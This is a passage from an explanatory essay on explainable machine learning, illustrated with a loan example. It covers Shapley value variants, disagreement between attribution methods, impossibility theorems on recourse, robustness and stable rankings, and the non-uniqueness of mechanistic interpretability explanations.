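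What counts as "nearest" also depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With ordinary squared distance, the nearest values that would have given him an average prediction were a grade average of 8.4, about twice what the usual scale allows, and an exam score of 20.6. When the researchers scaled each feature by how much it typically varies, the nearest values were an exam score of 34.9 and an unchanged grade average.

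### One model, two correct attributions

Explanation methods can disagree even about a simple model. Suppose the bank records whether an applicant has a steady job and whether she pays payroll tax, writing +1 for yes and −1 for no. Among its customers the two features always match, and half of them have +1 for both. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second. For an applicant with +1 for both, the output is 1 and the average output is 0, so there is 1 point to divide between the two features.

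The formula needs v(S) for each set of known features. This is difficult when only the tax feature is known, because the bank must decide how to fill in the job feature. The *interventional* version draws it from all customers, which gives an average of 0. The *conditional* version draws it only from customers who pay payroll tax. They all have jobs, so the average is 1.

| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
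|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Job only | 1 | 1 |
| Tax only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Two features have two possible orders, each with a weight of one half. In each bracket below, the first difference applies when the feature comes first, and the second when it comes last.

- Interventional, job: ½ [(1 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 1
- Interventional, tax: ½ [(0 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0
- Conditional, job: ½ [(1 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = ½
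- Conditional, tax: ½ [(1 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = ½

Both versions use Shapley's formula correctly, and in both the credit adds up to 1. One gives no credit to the tax feature, which the model never uses, while the other gives it half.

This can happen even when the features match only some of the time, as in the variant of the example that *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives. If they match for 90% of customers, the conditional shares are 0.6 and 0.4. The two versions give the same shares only when the features are statistically independent.

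### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use nearly the same example to argue that the conditional version is a mistake because it mixes up the effect of setting a feature with what someone could infer from seeing it. They point out that a program's inputs cause its output, and that changing the tax feature while leaving the job feature alone does not change the output.

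The interventional version has its own weakness. To get the 0 in the table, it runs the model on a person who pays payroll tax but has no steady job, and the bank has no such customers. We know what this toy model outputs for that person, but a neural network might output almost anything for a kind of person absent from its training data, and the attribution would include that output. Counterfactuals have the same problem. The nearest record with a different output changes only the job feature, so it too describes a kind of customer the bank doesn't have. A search restricted to realistic records would change both features.

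Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each side is right about different tasks. In their first test, they trained a logistic regression on loans from a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by one version or the other, and then set the features to their average values one by one in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is its weight times its distance from the average, and setting the feature to its average removes exactly that amount. The test does confirm that the interventional version describes which features the model responds to.

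In the second test, Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the 1,000 genes. They then fitted a type of linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Here the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because it gave credit to genes that the model had dropped. A biologist wants to find the genes that affect the response and doesn't care which of several equivalent predictors the model happened to use.

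If the feature that the bank's model doesn't use is membership of a protected group, the interventional version correctly gives it zero. The conditional version may give it a large share, which warns that other features could be acting as proxies for it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, worry that such a share would lead people to believe, wrongly, that the model uses the feature. Chen and colleagues see it as a possible tool for detecting hidden bias. A bank accused of discrimination has reason to prefer the interventional version, and its accuser the conditional one, so a regulator who receives Shapley values needs to know which version was used. Rudin found the same ambiguity in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, where race could explain the scores without being an input.

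A further proposal, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), bases the calculation on how the features influence one another in the world. The result equals the interventional version if a common cause makes two features match, and the conditional version if each feature influences the other. This approach is principled, but the bank would need to know the causal structure. Wachter and colleagues consider accurate causal models hard to build, even for a handful of medical measurements.

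### Many Shapley values

Advocates often justify Shapley values by a theorem that only one way of dividing the payoff has certain attractive properties. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this theorem settles little, because it applies only after someone has chosen the payoff function v, and researchers have chosen v in many ways. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version of v, but because that is hard to compute, they approximated it by assuming independent features, which produces the interventional version.

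Computing the conditional version straight from the bank's records can give badly misleading results. Suppose no past customer shares any of the applicant's exact values, which is common when features are measured finely. The first feature the calculation reveals then identifies her uniquely and gets all the credit. Averaged over every order, all features get equal shares, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional method still gave credit to the other seven. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would have made all ten shares identical.

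They favour *Baseline Shapley*, which fills in unknown features from a single reference case. It always gives zero to features the model doesn't use, and the bank can choose a reference applicant of the same age, so that the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. But *Integrated Gradients* is equally well justified, since each method is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms. Integrated Gradients moves all the features smoothly from the reference case to the real one and adds up each feature's effect along the way. The two methods can disagree even when they use the same reference case. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³, with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (5, 1), the total to divide is 216. Baseline Shapley divides it into 170 and 46, and Integrated Gradients into 180 and 36.

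### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. When comparing explanations, they cared about which features came top, in what order and with what sign, and nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers.

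Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four of them compare the top k features of two explanations: the share that appear in both lists, the share that also have the same rank, the share that also have the same sign, and the share that match in both rank and sign. If one method lists debt ratio, income and age, and another lists income, debt ratio and age, the first measure is 1 and the second is 1/3. The other two compare how the methods order a whole set of features, one by rank correlation and one by counting the pairs that both methods put in the same order.

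They applied LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients to eight predictive models (by their own count) and four datasets: COMPAS scores, German credit records, news articles and photographs. The amount of disagreement varied enormously:

- For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that the two orderings ran partly in opposite directions.
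- For news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.
- For photographs divided into large patches, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. For individual pixels, the correlation between two gradient methods was 0.001.

Explanation methods don't disagree at a single rate. Their disagreement tended to be worse with more features, and it was similar or worse for neural networks compared with logistic regression.

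In a separate survey, 25 people compared pairs of conflicting explanations. When forced to choose, they picked SHAP 67% of the time and one of the gradient methods only 7% of the time, often because they liked the theory behind a method or because its result matched their intuition. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary heuristics or came from people who did not know how to resolve a disagreement. That figure covers only the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two used a measure such as fidelity.

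Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models across 24 datasets and found that models with the same predictions can receive substantially different attributions. Attributions agreed strongly between models of the same type, but much less between different types, such as a linear model and a tree-based one. A bank that replaces one accurate model with another may therefore change the explanations its customers receive without changing its decisions.

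Language models can also give both kinds of explanation for their own decisions. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examines these explanations in the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. The features that ChatGPT-5 and especially Llama-3.1 scored as important overlapped little with the features they changed in their counterfactuals. The overlap was greater for Claude-4.6. The amount of overlap doesn't establish whether the explanations are correct. Correct explanations can differ because changing an important feature may not be enough to reverse a decision, and a model could also give consistent explanations that misdescribe its computation.

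### Do the methods need to agree?

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that these methods calculate different things, so it is unsurprising that their results differ. It holds that a disagreement is informative only if both methods use the same value function v, the same baseline and the same way of altering the input, and it recommends checking these first.

Krishna and colleagues found that their four gradient methods split into two pairs, with strong agreement within each pair and strong disagreement between them. Much of the disagreement arises because the pairs compute different quantities. A plain gradient is the rate at which the output changes as a feature rises, and SmoothGrad averages that rate over noisy copies of the input. Gradient × Input multiplies the rate by the feature's value, as does Integrated Gradients if its baseline is zero. For a linear model, the first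 pair returns each feature's weight and the second returns the weight times the value, so the two pairs need not rank features in the same order.

Two explanations can give the same feature opposite signs and both be correct. One of the data scientists complained that bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. This can happen when the applicant has no bankruptcies. The gradient is positive because a bankruptcy would make denial more likely, while the Shapley value is negative because having none makes denial less likely than for the average applicant. Explaining both results in words would avoid the confusion.

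The reply works less well when the differences come from settings that no user chose. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, emphasises that a single method can give conflicting explanations. If an engineer covers parts of a picture with a grey square to see which parts matter to the network's output, changing the size of the square can move the highlighted area. The engineer asked only one question, even if each size could be said to answer a different one. The same problem arises with σ in LIME, which sets the width of the neighbourhood around an applicant's case, because the applicant has no view on how wide it should be.

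*GRANITE* (2026) therefore defines the problem more narrowly. It counts only differences that come from how a method fills in missing features or handles *interactions*, where the effect of one feature depends on another. It excludes other differences, such as those between local and global explanations. It then looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree. If the bank knew those regions, it could give a plain attribution to applicants inside them and a more careful account to everyone else. Some disagreement will still remain, because no attribution method can have every property that people want.

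### Training a model so that its explanations agree

The other reply is to change the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, train neural networks to minimise

(1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × disagreement,

where the second term shrinks as the attributions from two chosen methods become more correlated. They chose plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, which they treat here as the average gradient along the path. On housing data from California, with λ at 0.5, the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. It also rose from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME, which had no part in the training. The cost in accuracy was under two percentage points on a dataset about electricity, and the networks still beat linear models on all three datasets.

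This might work by making the networks more linear. If a model's output rises in a straight line, its slope at one point equals its average slope along a path, so several calculations give similar answers. The networks did become more linear as λ grew. But when Schwarzschild and colleagues made networks more linear with another standard technique, agreement hardly improved, so linearity cannot fully explain the effect.

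Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence that they are faithful, meaning that they match what the model computes, because methods that share an assumption can share its errors. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested how disagreement between six attribution methods relates to bias, using two small language models. They trained the models on meaningless strings with random labels, so that no word or position deserved more credit than another, and measured how far each method departed from an even spread of credit. The method that differed most from the others was also the most biased in all six comparisons for position and in four of six for word type.

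An outlier therefore deserves suspicion. However, the result is partly built into the set-up, because when most methods lie fairly near the even spread, any method far from the rest will usually be far from the even spread too. Kamp and colleagues also found no clear sign that the methods closest to the others were the least biased.

Agreement produced by training is even weaker evidence, because the training rewards agreement whether or not the explanations are right. Two methods that always ranked features alphabetically would agree perfectly. Schwarzschild and colleagues accept that consensus alone does not make a model more interpretable, and they separately checked the explanations by adding random, useless features to the data. On the electricity data, such a feature appeared among LIME's top five in 11.8% of cases after ordinary training and 9.1% after consensus training. For SmoothGrad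 on bank marketing data, the figure fell from 43.1% to below 1%.

Those results are evidence that the training didn't make the explanations meaningless. But they don't show that the methods rank the useful features correctly, which is what a loan applicant needs. To check the ranking, the bank would have to change those features and rerun the model, or test the methods on a model whose workings it already knows. If the old model has already rejected the applicant, retraining can't explain that decision, because the new explanations describe a different model.

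## Can one explanation have every property we want?

Some disagreements between explanations disappear once the bank fixes its settings or asks a more precise question. Others remain whatever method the bank uses, because the properties people want contradict each other. Researchers have proved several such conflicts since 2022. Each proof applies to specific definitions of specific properties, so the bank can usually avoid the conflict by asking for something slightly different.

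Two of these results use the word "complete", with unrelated meanings. An attribution method has *additive completeness* if its numbers sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, as Shapley values do. A ranking of features has *ranking completeness* if it orders every pair of features, with no ties. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points above average, and a method attributes 10 points each to her income and her debt ratio. These attributions are additively complete because they sum to 20, but they don't give a complete ranking because the features tie. Ranking income above debt ratio would be complete, but it wouldn't be additively complete because a ranking has no numbers to sum.

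### Advice that works and never jumps

People want explanations to provide *recourse*, which means identifying changes that an affected person could make to obtain a different decision. They also want explanations to be *robust*, so that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the explanation. Otherwise, two nearly identical applicants could get very different advice. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no attribution method can guarantee both properties for every model.

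Their definition of recourse is generous. Together, the numbers in an attribution form an arrow that starts at the person's current features x. The attribution φ(x) provides recourse if

φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0,

where y is a set of features that would give the person a good enough outcome and lies within a distance δ, the furthest she can move. The length of the arrow doesn't matter. If several directions work, the method may choose any of them, and if nothing within reach would help, it may return anything at all. But it may not return zero to someone who needs to move and can. Robustness here means that φ is continuous, so it never jumps as x changes.

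One feature is enough to prove the conflict. In the paper's example, a website accepts a photo only if the person stands out from the background. Let x be the person's brightness minus the background's. The score is x², the website accepts scores of at least 1, and the applicant can change x by at most 1.

1. At x = −0.5, the person is a little darker than the background. Moving left to −1 gets the photo accepted. Moving right would only work from 1 onwards, which is 1.5 away and out of reach. The advice must therefore point left, so it is a negative number.
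2. At x = 0.5, the same reasoning in reverse means that the advice must be positive.
3. A continuous function that is negative at −0.5 and positive at 0.5 equals zero somewhere in between.
4. Everyone in between has a rejected photo and can fix it, by moving left if x is at most 0 and right if x is at least 0. Zero is therefore not allowed anywhere in this range, and no continuous advice can provide recourse to everyone.

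In this example the zero has to fall at x = 0, where both directions work, so the person with the most options gets no advice. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, gives 2x for this model and therefore returns zero to her. Counterfactual explanations, by contrast, always provide recourse if it exists, but their advice jumps from "darker" to "lighter" as x passes zero.

Fokkema and colleagues also ran several methods on real pictures. For one rejected photo, the gradient methods gave every pixel a zero, while one version of LIME gave every pixel a large positive value, which amounts to advice to brighten the whole picture. Brightening every pixel equally doesn't change the contrast, so this advice was no more useful than the zeros.

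The theorem shows that a problematic model exists for almost any reasonable way of measuring the outcome, not that every model is problematic. With a single feature, robust recourse is possible exactly when we can give everyone a direction that works without the "move left" group touching the "move right" group. (The method can tell people who already have a good outcome to stay put. They may sit right next to either group, as long as nobody on the edge of their own group is told to move.) In the photo example, the two groups meet at zero. In a linear model, everyone should move the same way, so there is no conflict.

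Advice based on the nearest counterfactual is also robust if the accepted cases form a *convex* region, meaning that every point on a straight line between two accepted cases is accepted too. The bank's two-line rule produces a convex region: if we plot income against yearly debt payments, the accepted applicants fill a wedge with no dents. Suppose the bank also starts approving anyone with large savings, whatever their income. The region is no longer convex, and the bank could now tell one of two similar applicants to earn more and the other to save more.

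How much this matters is debatable, since both letters contain advice that works. Fokkema and colleagues put recourse first and treat robustness as secondary, which seems right for someone who wants a loan. But they warn against dismissing the jumps as rare. Even if almost nobody is exactly at the point where the advice switches, everyone close to it has a near neighbour who gets very different advice.

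One remedy is to return several attributions instead of one, so that the person at zero learns that she can move in either direction. Fokkema and colleagues suggest this as a preliminary idea, without proving that it restores robustness. If the website lists only the options within reach, the list still changes abruptly, with one option at −0.01, both at 0, and only the other at 0.01. If it instead lists both options with their distances, the list changes smoothly. At −0.5 it reads "0.5 darker or 1.5 lighter", and at 0 it reads "1 darker or 1 lighter". The applicant then has to judge which change she can manage.

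Another remedy is to explain the decision more abstractly. "Increase the contrast" is correct advice for every rejected photo, and it doesn't change at zero.

### What an attribution reveals about a model's behaviour

Fokkema and colleagues' conflict arises where the right advice changes direction. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a result that can apply to any applicant. They consider someone who sees only an attribution and wants to know how the model behaves near a particular case. They call the practical question behind such a request an *end-task*, and they concentrate on two:

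- **Recourse.** Would raising this feature raise or lower the output?
- **Spurious features.** Does the output respond at all to something that should be irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray?

The result covers methods that are both additively complete and *linear*. The model itself need not be linear. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would have if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for rich enough classes of models, no such method can guarantee better results than random guessing on either end-task.

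The reason is easiest to see with one feature. Suppose two loan models each calculate a score from income alone. Between the values below, the score changes in a straight line. The applicant earns 40,000, and the baseline is a reference customer who earns 60,000.

| Yearly income | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 45 | 55 |
| 40,000 (applicant) | 50 | 50 |
| 45,000 | 55 | 45 |
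| 60,000 (reference) | 30 | 30 |

Income is the only feature, so under additive completeness its attribution must equal the whole difference between the two customers' scores, which is 50 − 30 = 20 points for both models. Yet earning 5,000 more would raise the applicant's score by 5 points under model A and lower it by 5 under model B, and someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which model scored her. If both models gave the reference customer 50 points instead, the attribution would be zero, even though income affects the applicant's score in both.

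The general proof works the same way. For any model and any attribution value we choose, the class contains another model that behaves identically near the applicant but differs farther away so as to produce that value. Linearity extends this to models with many features, because the proof can use a model in which only one feature has any effect.

The bending is possible only if the baseline gives some weight to values outside the applicant's neighbourhood and the class of models includes functions made of a few straight pieces. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions. Linear models can't bend, so the theorem does not apply to them. It therefore does not conflict with the loan test by Chen and colleagues, in which interventional Shapley values correctly identified the features that a logistic regression responded to.

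"Random guessing" has an exact meaning in the theorem. Suppose an analyst uses the attribution to decide whether to warn the applicant that a raise would hurt her score. *Sensitivity* is the probability that he gives the warning when it is true, and *specificity* is the probability that he stays silent when it is false. Both refer to the worst case among the possible models. The theorem states that

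specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

An analyst who ignores the attribution and gives the warning at random 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 70%, which already reaches this limit.

Judging SHAP by its worst case sets a demanding standard. Models A and B both give a lower score to someone earning 60,000 than to someone earning 40,000, and few banks would use such a model. A bank that knows its score never falls as income rises can already rule out model B. The theorem therefore doesn't show that SHAP fails on a typical loan model. Bilodeau and colleagues also offer two pieces of evidence about less extreme cases.

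The first is a calculation for the simple models f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a comes from a bell curve centred on zero. For a certain range of baselines, the attribution and the slope at x = 1 differ in sign between a quarter and half of the time. The second is an experiment on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. The researchers trained ten neural networks on each dataset and compared the attributions with the effect of changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

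It makes sense that local methods did better, since both end-tasks are about small changes. The gradient at 40,000 is positive for model A and negative for model B, so the applicant can use it to answer her question about a small raise. It would mislead her about a large one, because under model A she would lose 20 points with a raise to 60,000.

People do draw the inferences that the theorem undermines. Bilodeau and colleagues quote researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival measure.

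Their alternative is to query the model repeatedly, as the bank could to check a counterfactual explanation. To test whether the model responds to a watermark, an engineer changes the watermark at random many times and checks whether the output changes. If at least one in 20 of the possible changes would reveal an effect, 45 random tries have a 90% chance of finding it. The engineer needs to know a limit on how steeply the output can change, because otherwise the effect could be confined to a range too narrow for random tries to hit.

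Querying can take a lot of computation. In Bilodeau and colleagues' example, the watermark covers ten pixels, and the engineer wants to know whether changing them by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms if the output doesn't respond at all. In the worst case, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Querying a loan model with a few features takes little computation, but someone with access to the model has to run the queries and decide beforehand exactly what to ask.

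### Ranking features that carry the same information

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study what happens to explanations when the bank retrains its model. Their result concerns global rankings, which order features by importance across all applicants. A common measure of importance is the average size of a feature's Shapley values, ignoring their signs.

Caraker and colleagues prove that, when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and ranking-complete all at once. A *faithful* ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance. A *stable* ranking is the same for every model that training might produce. A *ranking-complete* one orders every pair of features.

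The proof uses two models trained on the same records, one relying more on income and the other on the debt ratio. Stability means both models get the same ranking, and a complete ranking has to place one of the two features above the other. If income is higher, the ranking is unfaithful to the model that relies more on the debt ratio, and if the debt ratio is higher, it is unfaithful to the other model.

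Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. The core theorem assumes only that two such models exist, and it doesn't depend on the type of model or the attribution method. Their numerical predictions for specific types of model need further assumptions, some of which hold only roughly in practice.

Correlation makes such pairs of models likely. Suppose two features are interchangeable in the data, so that swapping them doesn't change how well either predicts repayment. Swapping their roles in any accurate model then produces an equally accurate model with their importances reversed. Both models belong to the Rashomon set, the set of models that fit about equally well. If the training procedure is not biased toward either feature, each order of importance comes up half the time, so two separately trained models disagree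 about the order with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × ½, or 50%.

*Gradient boosting*, a popular method for tabular data, builds decision trees one after another, and each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. When two features are correlated, the one the first tree happens to use captures most of the information they share, which leaves less for the other to contribute. A random forest trains its trees independently, so these chance choices tend to average out as the number of trees grows.

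Real features are rarely interchangeable, and correlation alone does not make their order of importance random. In a dataset on breast tumours, two measures of size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places 48% of the time. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped only 2% of the time because one feature was clearly more important. Caraker and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a credit model in which income and debt ratio swap about half the time. But in their own simulated credit data, where those two features had a correlation of 0.99, they swapped 8% of the time. In real loan data from the company Lending Club, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs, none of them unstable.

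Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets to see how common the problem is. They counted a dataset as unstable if it had a correlated pair of features whose order was different in at least three of the 20 models. They found that 52 datasets, or 68%, were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for larger ones, as expected, because more features make more pairs and one unstable pair is enough. Caraker and colleagues introduce the 68% as if the most important feature had changed in all those datasets, but the survey did not measure that. An unstable pair near the bottom of the ranking would not matter to most readers.

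Their simulation of loan refusals is closer to what an applicant would notice. It used five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and 25 models trained with different random seeds. For 43% of the rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on which model the bank used. That figure is large largely because the simulation kept the five kinds of income separate, whereas a bank could add them up before training.

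Switching to conditional Shapley values doesn't always resolve the conflict. Caraker and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises if the two features have equal effects and symmetrical positions in the causal structure.

### Averaging over models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to give up ranking completeness. The bank trains perhaps 25 models with different random seeds, calculates each feature's importance in each model, and averages the results. It then tests whether the difference between two features is large compared with its variation from model to model:

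Z = |average difference| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M),

where M is the number of models. If Z is below 1.96, the bank reports a tie. For example, suppose income is more important than the debt ratio by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 25 models the denominator is 0.10/5 = 0.02, so Z is 1 and the features tie. If the standard deviation were 0.04, Z would be 2.5 and the bank could put income first.

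The ties are essential because averaging shrinks the difference between two interchangeable features but leaves it equally likely to favour either one. A bank that averaged and then ranked the features without allowing ties would still order them at random.

When two features differ slightly in importance, averaging eventually finds the right order, but it can take many models. To reduce the chance of a wrong order to 5%, the bank needs about 2.71 × σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the true difference in importance and σ is its standard deviation between models. For the two measures of tumour size, Δ/σ was about 0.15, which means roughly 120 models. With 25 models, their order still flipped 29.8% of the time. The reported rate fell to zero with 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50, so they were probably comparing one average with itself.

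Averaging also changes what is being explained. One particular model rejected the applicant, but the average describes what models trained on the bank's data tend to rely on. If the deployed model depends almost entirely on income while most of the other 24 depend on the debt ratio, the average could rank the debt ratio first. That ranking would describe the data accurately but give the wrong reason for her rejection. As Caraker and colleagues acknowledge, a fixed model's ranking is perfectly reproducible, and the instability appears only when someone retrains the model or compares it with another.

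Even a tie is not strictly faithful to the deployed model. By the paper's definition, a faithful ranking must put income above the debt ratio whenever the model does, and a tie does not. Strict faithfulness and stability conflict whenever two models order a pair of features differently, whether or not the ranking must be complete. Reporting a tie works only if faithfulness means never contradicting the model, which allows an explanation to leave things out.

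Averaging also affects additive completeness. If the bank averaged an applicant's Shapley values over 25 models, keeping their signs, the averaged values would add up to the difference between the average of her 25 scores and the average baseline, but she received only one of those scores.

The average is therefore most useful to a regulator or researcher who wants conclusions that will still hold after the model is retrained. For someone who needs to know about the deployed model, such as an engineer looking for a fault, Caraker and colleagues recommend giving both the average and that model's own attributions, with a warning about which of these are unstable. They also suggest reporting the total importance of a group of correlated features, which usually changes much less than the order of the features within it. The bank could say that income and debt ratio together were the main factors,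 if this is also true of the model it used.

### Properties that come in degrees

The proofs above treat each property as something a method either has or lacks. Many conflicts are less absolute, and a bank can accept a slightly less faithful explanation in return for one that is shorter or varies less between applicants. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, turn this choice into an optimisation problem. They give each property a *loss*, a number that is lower when an explanation has more of the property, and search for the explanation E that minimises a weighted sum:

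λ₁ × loss₁(E) + λ₂ × loss₂(E) + …

The user sets the weights λ. The main losses are:

- **Faithfulness.** The squared distance between the explanation and the model's gradient.
- **Robustness.** The squared difference between the explanations for different inputs, with more weight on similar inputs.
- **Smoothness.** The squared difference between the values given to similar features, such as neighbouring pixels.
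- **Complexity.** The sum of the sizes of all the values, which pushes small ones to zero and so shortens the explanation.

According to Tadesse and colleagues, an explanation can be the best possible on all four properties only if the model is linear, because only a linear model has the same gradient everywhere.

The photo example shows how the weights work. The gradient of x² is −1 at x = −0.5 and 1 at x = 0.5. Suppose the website explains only these two cases, giving them the values w₁ and w₂, and minimises

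λ[(w₁ + 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²] + (1 − λ)(w₁ − w₂)².

The first part measures unfaithfulness and the second measures how much the two explanations differ. For any λ above zero, the solution is w₂ = λ/(2 − λ) and w₁ = −w₂. With λ = 1, the explanations match the gradients exactly, at −1 and 1. With λ = ½, they move closer together, to −⅓ and ⅓, and they approach zero as λ does. The website can choose any point between these extremes.

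But no choice of weight helps the person at x = 0. Her gradient is zero, and by symmetry so is any compromise between her neighbours on the left and right. Tadesse and colleagues can trade faithfulness against robustness because they measure both by degree. Fokkema and colleagues require usable advice for everyone who could get a photo accepted, and an average over many people can be good even when one of them receives no usable advice.

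The best weights depend on the task. Tadesse and colleagues cite earlier user studies in which people did better with faithful explanations when auditing a model, and with robust ones when reasoning about what would happen in new cases. Such findings are hard to act on with older methods. SmoothGrad, for example, lets users choose how much noise to add, and more noise is supposed to make explanations more robust but somewhat less faithful. When Tadesse and colleagues tried this on a cubic function, more noise made the explanations less faithful and had no effect on robustness as they measured it. On an exponential function, more noise could reduce both faithfulness and robustness.

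Tadesse and colleagues also compared their method with two others that handle several properties at once. One mixes existing explanations in the best proportions, so those explanations limit how well it can do. The other uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a random collection of explanations by repeated selection, and gives the user little control over which compromises it finds. Their method found better compromises than the first and covered the range of compromises more evenly than the second. They scored every method by the losses that theirs minimises directly, which partly explains this result. The comparison still shows how far the other methods fall short of what is possible by those measures.

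Robustness also makes the explanations depend on one another. To make an applicant's explanation similar to her neighbours', the bank has to know theirs, which depend on their neighbours' too. If the bank has the whole list of applicants in advance, it can solve for all the explanations together. For applicants who arrive one at a time, Tadesse and colleagues treat the model's gradients as noisy measurements of a smoother explanation function and estimate that function with *Gaussian process regression*, a standard statistical method for fitting curves. As they added sample points, the estimated explanations came close to those computed from the full list. Some combinations of properties remain slow to optimise. Most of the detailed comparisons also used simple mathematical functions with three inputs, far fewer than a typical credit file contains.

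## Does looking inside a network give one true account?

The bank could study how a neural network computes instead of testing it from the outside. In one sense this gives a single true account, because an engineer can record every weight and every *activation*, the number a unit computes for a particular input. But for a large network that record contains billions of numbers, and nobody can read it.

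*Mechanistic interpretability* tries to replace the record with the much shorter algorithm that the network runs. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. They mention a comparison with reverse-engineering a compiled program, which means recovering the program's logic from its machine code.

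### Two ways to look for an algorithm

Suppose the bank has two records of whether an applicant has a job, one from her employer and one from the tax office. It trains a tiny network to flag her application if the records disagree. This function is called *exclusive or*, or XOR, and it outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One program could compute it by checking that at least one record shows a job and that they don't both show one. Another could check whether only the employer's record shows a job, then whether only the tax office's does, and flag the application in either case. The two programs give the same output for all four possible inputs, so we can't tell from the outputs which one the network runs, if it runs either.

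Some researchers first look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself. They delete everything else and check that the outputs stay the same. Then they interpret each neuron in the circuit, perhaps finding one that is active only when both records contain a yes.

Others start with a candidate algorithm and search the network's activations for its intermediate values. Suppose they think a certain neuron stores whether both records are "yes". They run the network on two yeses and save that neuron's activation. Then they run it on one yes and one no, but replace the neuron's activation with the saved one. If the matching value in the candidate algorithm were changed to "both are yes", the algorithm would stop flagging the application. If the network stops flagging it too, the two match on this swap. The share of possible swaps on which they match is called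 the *interchange intervention accuracy*, and a perfect score is 1.

### Thousands of perfect explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether either approach leads to a single explanation, using networks small enough for a computer to try the possibilities one by one. In their main example, a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations as a set of logic gates, which makes about 45,500 explanations. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found that both fitted the network, and that there were 159 ways of mapping them onto the neurons with perfect interchange accuracy.

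Some of this ambiguity comes from insisting that each neuron have a yes-or-no value, as another of their XOR networks shows. It has a neuron whose activation is highest when neither input is 1, lower when one of them is, and lowest when both are. Reading the neuron as a logic gate means cutting this range in two. A cut at −0.003 makes it a "not both" gate, and a cut at 0.321 makes it a "neither" gate. One circuit in this network has 24 interpretations, half using each cut. Describing the neuron as counting the inputs that are 1 would avoid the choice. The circuit search also didn't require circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 may differ only by connections that do nothing.

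But those explanations can't account for everything. In the same network, either of two neurons could be interpreted as representing whether at least one input is 1, and both interpretations passed the swap test perfectly.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping. The circuit counts are underestimates, because Méloux and colleagues tried only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

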